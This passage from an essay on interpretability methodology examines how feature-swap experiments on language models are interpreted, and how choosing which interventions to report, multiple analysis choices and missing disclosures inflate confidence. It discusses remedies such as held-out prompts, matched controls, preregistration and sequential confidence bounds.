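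Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if its only purpose is to help people predict or control a model. Nanda and colleagues took a similar position in 2025. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda's group wants researchers to choose measurable tasks that advance an ultimate goal, and to judge interpretability by success on those tasks. On this view, the California swap is valuable because it gives control over the answer, whichever account of the circuit is right.

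Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is useful only if it carries over to the real goal. Two explanations may do equally well on the test but make different predictions in the situation that matters, so the pragmatist also needs evidence that rules one of them out.

This reply is convincing when the explanations predict different results for an edit someone might want to make. Suppose we want to stop a model from naming the capital of Texas. If the model always reaches the answer through its Texas features, suppressing them should work for any city in the state. If it also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, the same edit may fail on questions about Dallas. We can't infer which to expect from the success of the California swap.

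Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. No experiment can distinguish the two, and for practical purposes nobody needs to. Rival accounts of a circuit are usually easier to distinguish, because researchers can set almost any part of a model to any value. Two accounts that name different components will therefore often predict different results for some experiment that nobody has run yet.

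### Which rivals the California swap excludes

The table applies the idea of the likelihood ratio to the California swap. The result counts only against rival explanations that led us to expect a different result.

| Rival account | Expected result of the swap | Excluded by "Sacramento"? |
|---|---|---|
| Any large edit in these layers disrupts the answer | "Austin" disappears, but no particular capital replaces it | Yes |
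| The model recites a memorised ending, and the state features have no influence | "Austin" remains | Yes |
| The shortcut from Dallas normally produces "Austin", and the state features prevail only when amplified | "Sacramento" | No |
| Other features, missing from the graph, also carry the state | "Sacramento" | No |

The other four swaps are further evidence against the first two rivals, but they barely count against the last two, because we would expect the swaps to succeed if either of those were true. Most of the rival labels discussed earlier also remain possible.

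### Building an experiment to separate two rivals

Suppose one researcher thinks the model finds Austin mainly through the state, and another thinks it relies mainly on the shortcut from Dallas. The test proposed earlier for the shortcut changes only the city features and holds the state features fixed. The two researchers can extend it by also varying the state features, setting each group of features to its natural values from either the Dallas or the Oakland prompt.

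| City features | State features | Answer if the state route dominates | Answer if the shortcut dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas | Austin | Austin |
| Dallas | California | Sacramento | Austin |
| Oakland | Texas | Austin | Sacramento |
| Oakland | California | Sacramento | Sacramento |

This assumes a similar shortcut from Oakland to Sacramento. The mixed combinations distinguish between the rival explanations, and the matching ones show whether the procedure leaves ordinary answers intact.

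The researchers can also measure how much each route contributes. Let *Y* be the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento". If the city moves *Y* by *s* towards its own state's capital, the state moves it by *t*, and the two effects add, then

*t* = [*Y*(Dallas, Texas) − *Y*(Dallas, California)] / 2

*s* = [*Y*(Dallas, Texas) − *Y*(Oakland, Texas)] / 2.

Any general preference for one of the two names cancels out. Suppose the four values of *Y*, in the order of the table, are 6, −4, 4 and −6. Then *t* = (6 + 4)/2 = 5 and *s* = (6 − 4)/2 = 1, so the state route contributes five times as much as the shortcut. The Oakland rows give a second estimate of *t*, also (4 + 6)/2 = 5. If the two estimates differed, the effects would not simply add, and no single ratio would describe them.

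A large *s* would still have two possible explanations. The model might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or the Dallas features might carry information about Texas that the chosen state features miss. To separate these, the researchers could repeat the experiment with "The state containing Dallas joined the Union in the year", where the answer is 1845 for Texas and 1850 for California. A memorised link to Austin would not help the model predict the year, so *s* should fall to about zero. If the Dallas features carried extra information about Texas, they should still favour 1845 when the state features come from California.

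## How does choosing which interventions to report inflate confidence?

The likelihood ratios in earlier sections assume that researchers choose one experiment, run it and report the result. But an intervention takes little time to run, so a researcher can try dozens of versions and publish the one that worked best. This need not be dishonest. Trying a larger steering factor is sensible when the first has no effect, but a success on the fifth attempt is weaker evidence than a success on the first.

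### Where choice enters

A feature intervention involves at least seven choices. Ameisen and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues are fairly open about how they made them:

| Choice | What the researchers disclose |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried |
| Features | They set the pruning thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary |
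| Grouping into supernodes | The strategy depends on the analysis, but they fixed the groups before measuring any effects |
| Layer range | They typically tried several and used the one with the largest effect |
| Steering factor | "Somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven" |
| Output measure | They treat effects on the model's actual output as the most important evidence |
| Results shown | Success cases, which they call "undoubtedly a biased sample" |

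Ten layer ranges, four steering factors, two groupings and two output measures combine to give 160 versions of one experiment on one prompt.

The figure of a quarter is the share of graphs from which the researchers learned something, so we can't infer from it how often an intervention failed.

In the acronym example, Ameisen's team suppressed one supernode at a time and, for each, chose the last layer of the intervention range that lowered the score of "DAG" the most. It was reasonable to try several ranges, because a short one misses part of a feature's effect and a long one hides knock-on effects. But picking the range with the largest effect on the answer exaggerates that effect. It probably exaggerates the changes in the other supernodes less, because the researchers did not choose the range to maximise those changes.

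Ameisen and colleagues note that many of their case studies succeeded, which seems at odds with their broader measurements, where predictions became much worse many layers after the edit. They suspect a combination of causes. Choosing the most effective range of layers in the case studies would produce such a gap, because the broader measurements averaged over layers.

### The best of twenty tries

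Suppose a false account of a circuit passes a test with probability 0.05, and a true account passes with probability 0.9. One pass on one try then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.05 = 18. If the researcher instead tries *k* independent settings and reports the best, an account that passes each try with probability *p* will pass at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Settings tried | False account passes at least once | True account passes at least once | Likelihood ratio |
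|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 18 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.23 | nearly 1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 0.40 | nearly 1 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.64 | nearly 1 | 1.6 |

A reader who first thought the two accounts equally likely should give the true one a probability of 95% if the pass came on the only try, but 61% if it was the best of 20 tries. The published result looks the same in both cases.

A search also makes failure more informative. A true account would almost never fail all 20 tries, but a false one would 36% of the time. A researcher who finds nothing after a long search therefore has good reason to drop the account. Readers seldom see this evidence, because few people write up such searches.

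Twenty settings are rarely 20 independent tries, though. An edit to layers 1 to 8 mostly overlaps with an edit to layers 1 to 9, so the two will usually pass or fail together. If all 20 settings always agreed, the search would do no harm and the ratio would stay at 18. If they fell into four blocks of five, and the settings within each block always agreed, the search would amount to four independent tries and the ratio would be 5.4. Dependence can also make a search more misleading than independent tries would be. If a false account always passed at exactly one of the 20 settings, and nobody could tell in advance which, the search would always succeed and the ratio would be about 1. Results at neighbouring layers and similar steering factors are probably strongly correlated, so Anthropic's layer sweeps likely do much less harm than the worst case. A search over different prompts comes closer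 to independent tries.

### Leaving out the failures

Now suppose a researcher plans ten independent tests, passes four and describes only those four. With the same probabilities as before, each pass multiplies the likelihood ratio by 18, so a reader who takes the four for the whole set gets 18⁴, or about 105,000. But each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.1 / 0.95, and there were six:

18⁴ × (0.1 / 0.95)⁶ ≈ 0.14.

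The full results therefore favour the false account by about 7 to 1. With five passes and five failures, they would favour the true one by 24 to 1. The reader can't tell which situation applies without knowing how many tests the researcher ran. Ameisen's team did report an answer, 91, that did not fit the pattern suggested by the 98.

Selective reporting probably doesn't explain the five successful swaps on the Dallas prompt. Birardi and Paulo's random edits to Gemma produced the intended capital 4.6% of the time at the default settings. If Claude 3.5 Haiku is similar, a team swapping random features would need about 100 swaps for an even chance of five hits. Lindsey and colleagues also varied the strength, and their remark that some swaps "required" a larger injection suggests that smaller ones had failed. If they tried four strengths per swap, with independent results, about 27 random swaps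 would give the same chance. It seems unlikely that they discarded 22 or more failures. Selection could more easily have hidden a few states for which the swap doesn't work. The mechanism would then be real but less general than the five examples suggest.

### One behaviour, thousands of analyses

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much reasonable choices change the conclusions of automated circuit discovery, in which an algorithm searches a model for the connections that matter. Mahale's motive was the European Union's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. A circuit is useful as documentation only if a second competent analyst would arrive at a compatible one.

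Mahale used GPT-2 small and the sentences about Mary and John, and varied seven things:

- the quantity the search algorithm tries to preserve
- the values that replace a removed connection
- the kind of altered prompt that supplies those values
- the measure of performance
- the rule for how large the circuit should be
- the wording of the prompts
- the random sample of prompts.

Every option came from published software, and Mahale registered the plan publicly before the main run. The plan had 18,480 combinations, but one search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the size rule, so 7,561 produced a result.

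A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers dominate (early, middle or late) and how large the circuit is (sparse, moderate or distributed). Two randomly chosen combinations led to different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim was a distributed circuit in the early layers (41.1%), followed by a sparse circuit in the late layers (28.5%). Ignoring size, early layers dominated in 47.9% of the claims and late layers in 43.6%.

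An analyst with a favourite theory could therefore find a supporting result quickly. Three of these results drawn at random would have an 86% chance of including at least one early-layer circuit and an 82% chance of including at least one late-layer circuit.

Agreeing on a single choice in advance would not have helped much:

| What Mahale held constant or removed | Pairs of claims that differ |
|---|---|
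| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| The replacement values | 70.1% |
| The measure of performance | 59.4% |
| Circuit size removed from the claim | 57.3% |
| Size removed from the claim, and only circuits of equal size compared | 27.1% |

The last row is the fairest test of whether analysts would agree on where the behaviour happens, and they would still disagree about a quarter of the time.

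Mahale also drew random circuits of the same sizes. When only circuits of equal size were compared, 27.5% of the discovered pairs yielded different claims, against 42.3% of the random pairs. The search algorithms therefore find something about the model, but not enough to make different analysts agree. When circuits of different sizes were also compared, the random circuits were more consistent than the discovered ones, with 67.7% of pairs differing. This is because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every attention head and MLP layer in the model, so all such circuits yield the same claim.

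The headline figure probably overstates the disagreement among circuits that anyone would publish. About a third of the claims came from circuits with only ten connections, and the smallest circuits answered about 51% of the examples correctly. Few researchers would present such a circuit as an explanation. All circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same claim. Disagreement was still common between 20 and 2,000 connections, where two circuits of the same size led to different claims 34% to 58% of the time.

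Mahale also found evidence against the circuits being interchangeable versions of one mechanism, as the circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* seemed to be. Their agreement on which examples they answered correctly was barely above what their accuracies alone would produce (Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and it stayed below 0.05 at every size.

The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale acknowledges that the result might differ at larger scale. Mahale planned to repeat it on Pythia-160M but had not yet done so. The study also concerns search algorithms, not feature steering. Researchers who steer features make similar choices about replacement values, measures and size, but the 73.2% figure can't be applied to their experiments.

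### Patterns in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested a very large number of places and did not correct for those that would pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake in a language model. The researchers gave 300 IMDb film reviews to a copy of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing about sentiment. In each layer, they extracted the main directions along which the activations varied, then tested whether each direction correlated with the reviews being positive or negative. Many passed the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05. Even if no direction were related to sentiment, we would expect about ten out of 200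 such tests to pass.

A standard correction for the number of tests removes this kind of error, but it would not remove another result from the same network. A simple classifier trained on the random activations predicted the sentiment of new reviews better than chance. As in the random models that Heap and colleagues studied, the activations still carry information about the words, and words like "awful" predict sentiment. The classifier's success is therefore evidence about the reviews rather than about anything the network learned.

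A random network is a less useful control for the California swap because it would not answer "Austin" even before the swap. Random features in the trained model are a closer equivalent of the dead salmon in this case.

### What papers disclose

Readers can allow for a search only if they know about it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited a related kind of disclosure, the reporting of identification assumptions. These are conditions that must hold for a result to support a causal claim, such as that a patch doesn't activate a dormant route. Economists routinely state such assumptions at the start of a paper, and Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same.

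They scored papers on four questions:

- What kind of causal claim does the abstract make?
- Does the paper state its identification assumptions?
- Does it include a test that could have proved the claim wrong?
- Does it offer a performance measure, such as faithfulness, in place of the missing assumptions?

In a first audit, one coder examined ten well-known papers, including their main text. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. None had a test that met the standard for the third question, and three had a partial one. In a second audit, two coders independently scored 30 papers and found no section on identification assumptions in any. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 offered a performance measure in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders.

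The second audit is weak evidence. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not check whether the main text contained the section. They also disagreed often. They gave the same score on whether a paper discloses its assumptions 57% of the time, with a kappa of 0.26. Lin and Liu argue that this disagreement is a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but an unclear scoring rule would also produce it. The first audit is stronger evidence that the sections are missing, though its ten papers were hand-picked.

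Neither audit counted undisclosed searches, and it is hard to see how one could from published papers. A discarded steering factor leaves no trace.

### Why a case study may not need a success rate

Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. Such a claim doesn't require a success rate. If Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme in one poem, it is capable of planning rhymes, even if graphs for a hundred other prompts showed nothing. Similarly, biologists can report a new organelle in one type of cell without surveying all the others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts exploratory work from its statistical demands, because such work is meant to produce hypotheses.

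This is a good defence of selecting prompts, but not of selecting settings. Choosing a prompt because its graph is clear limits how widely the finding applies, whereas choosing the one steering factor out of 20 that gave the predicted answer weakens the evidence that the mechanism exists even on that prompt. Choosing prompts according to whether the intervention worked also weakens the evidence, because some prompts will give the predicted result by luck even if the account is false.

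Lindsey's team sensibly tried to run their validation experiments only after deciding which case studies were interesting. They had also fixed the labels and groups by then, so they could not choose which case to write up or what to call the features based on a lucky intervention. They could still choose the layer ranges and steering factors, however, and they say they did not formally register hypotheses or run a blinded comparison.

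"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" sometimes reports how often a finding held. For example, it reports features for planned words in about half of the poems investigated and offers two explanations for the rest. The transcoder may lack the relevant features, or the model may not always plan. A reader who knows this will not conclude that the model plans every rhyme.

Disclosure helps in a similar way. Readers who know that Ameisen's team used the most effective layer range can treat the effect size as an upper limit and give more weight to results that a search over layers would not easily produce, such as the name of a particular capital.

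### Counting attempts and showing the whole sweep

The easiest remedy is for researchers to report how many prompts, feature groups and settings they tried, and how many worked. This requires no extra computing, and software can log the attempts automatically. But it relies on researchers to report honestly, and a single count means little when the attempts differ greatly.

Researchers can also show the results for every setting instead of only the best one. Ameisen's team did this for the features that respond to "Analytics" in the acronym example. According to the graph, these features act mainly through groups in layer 13 and beyond, so the team expected the effect on "DAG" to level off before layer 13 as they extended the range of patched layers, and then to shrink. They plotted the effect for every final layer. A prediction about the shape of the whole curve is easier to prove wrong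 than a prediction that an effect will appear somewhere along it. But part of the expected shape follows from the set-up, because constrained patching prevents later features from responding once the range includes them.

### Testing on new prompts

Researchers can search as much as they like on one set of prompts if they then fix every setting and test on another set. For example, they might choose the layer range and steering factor on questions about Oakland and Savannah, then use them unchanged for Dallas. With the earlier probabilities, the search would contribute a ratio of 1.6, and the new test would contribute the full 18 because it was run only once.

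Holding out prompts for testing leaves fewer for choosing features, and it works less well for feature experiments than for most of machine learning. Different features may be active on the new prompt, as Ameisen's team found with the word "during". The researchers then have to select and group features again, which brings back some of the freedom they meant to give up. A written rule for selecting features would avoid this, but the groups would be cruder than those a person would choose.

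### Giving the controls the same search

If the result reported for the real features is the best from 20 settings, the result reported for the control features should also be the best from 20. Birardi and Paulo did this for steering strength but not for combinations of features.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the arithmetic for a stricter version. Suppose the researchers draw 20 random sets of features, put each through the full search, and record its best result. If the real set were no different from the random ones, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of beating them all, or 4.8%, just below the usual threshold of 5%. More random sets allow smaller probabilities.

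The main advantage is that nobody has to work out how correlated the settings are, because the search helps every set equally. With the 160 versions of an experiment counted earlier, 20 controls would take 3,200 additional runs per prompt, which is a lot but not prohibitive for a short prompt. However, if the random sets differ from the real one in more than their labels, for instance by being less active, the real set may do better for that reason.

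### Fixing the prediction in advance

In preregistration, researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. Psychologists adopted it widely after many published findings failed to replicate, and preregistered psychology studies tend to report smaller effects and more negative results than studies that weren't preregistered.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues for the same practice in behavioural experiments that use language models in place of human participants. Vaccaro tested whether models exhibit anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt wording and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have found three models that all showed the human bias and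 presented this as a robust result.

Some economists have objected that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the problem, because expense used to limit how many versions people tried. This reply seems right, and it applies equally to feature interventions.

A more serious objection is that researchers can explore first, find what works and then register it as a prediction. Vaccaro's proposed form therefore asks researchers how many versions they tried during development and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. They could still hide the exploration, but only by explicitly lying on the form.

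The plan can include rules for adapting to results, such as starting a swap at a factor of +2 and moving to +4 and then +8 only if the top answer doesn't change. This rule allows at most three tries. If the tries were independent, a success would still have a likelihood ratio of about 7, and readers would know the number of tries without relying on the researchers' memory.

Preregistration takes planning, and it can commit researchers to an analysis that they later realise is poor. Mahale's registered comparison with random circuits gave a result in the wrong direction, and a breakdown by circuit size explained why. Mahale reported both the comparison and the breakdown, as Vaccaro recommends in such cases. Researchers can still run exploratory analyses if they label them as exploratory.

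### Checking results as they come in

Researchers often look at their results after every few prompts and stop when the evidence seems strong enough. This is another form of selection, because a fluctuating result will look convincing at some point if they keep checking. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts statistical methods that allow continuous checking.

The researcher first specifies which kinds of prompts and interventions the result covers, and how to score each run from 0 to 1, such as by the share of the right answer's lead that a patch restores. The goal is to estimate the average score over all such prompts and interventions.

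If the number of runs *n* is fixed in advance, a standard formula gives a margin of error around the measured average:

margin = √(ln(2/*δ*) / 2*n*),

where *δ* is the accepted probability of being wrong. With 1,000 runs and *δ* = 0.05, the margin is 0.043. The guarantee applies to one look at the data, after run 1,000. Someone who also looks after runs 100, 200 and so on has several chances to be misled.

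To allow a look after every run, Asiaee divides the 5% among all possible looks. The share for look *n* is

*δ*ₙ = 6*δ* / (π²*n*²).

These shares shrink quickly and add up to *δ*, however long the experiment lasts. Replacing *δ* with *δ*ₙ in the first formula gives a margin of 0.095 after 1,000 runs. Being free to stop at any time therefore roughly doubles the margin.

A second method reduces this price by treating the experiment as a series of bets. To test whether the true average could be 0.90, the researcher starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets before each run on whether the score will be above or below 0.90. After each run, the capital is multiplied by

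1 + *λ* × (score − 0.90),

where *λ* is the size of the bet, at most ½ in either direction. If the true average is 0.90, the bets are fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If it does reach 20, the researcher can reject 0.90. Suppose every score is 1 and the bet is always ½. The capital then grows by 5% per run and passes 20 after 62 runs. Doing this for every possible average leaves a range of values that the bets have not excluded. The range narrows quickly when the scores vary little, which the first method cannot exploit.

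Asiaee tried both methods on patches that restore parts of the GPT-2 small circuit for the Mary and John task. For a version with 13 attention heads, the betting method needed 102 runs to establish that average recovery was at least 90%, while the first method needed 1,875. But a version with only the three name movers passed the same threshold after 110 runs. The measurement of recovery was precise and valid, but it barely distinguished the two versions, so a researcher could not use it to determine which circuit is complete.

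The method also works when researchers deliberately search for failures. They can run the interventions they suspect will fail more often, then give each of those runs a lower weight in the average. For example, if the declared target includes an intervention 1% of the time but the researcher runs it 15.7% of the time, each run counts as 0.01 / 0.157, or about 0.064, of an ordinary run. The weighting corrects the average for the extra runs, but in Asiaee's comparisons this approach typically took more runs than ordinary sampling to reach a conclusion.

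When researchers pick the best of *K* components or circuits, Asiaee's simplest correction allows each candidate an error probability of *δ*/*K*. With 20 candidates, this widens the margin of error by about 35% if the number of runs stays fixed. Keeping the original margin takes about 81% more runs. Both increases are modest compared with the likelihood ratio's fall from 18 to 1.6.

These guarantees apply only to the declared target, and researchers can choose whichever target suits them. Asiaee tested compressed versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits by exchanging some of their internal values between images. When each value had a 10% chance of being exchanged, one version matched the original network in 99% of cases. At 50%, the same version matched it in 69%. A researcher who reported only the first figure would mislead readers without making any statistical error. The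 method also requires a population of prompts to sample from, so for a case study of a single prompt, such as the one about Dallas, running the same search on controls is a more practical safeguard.
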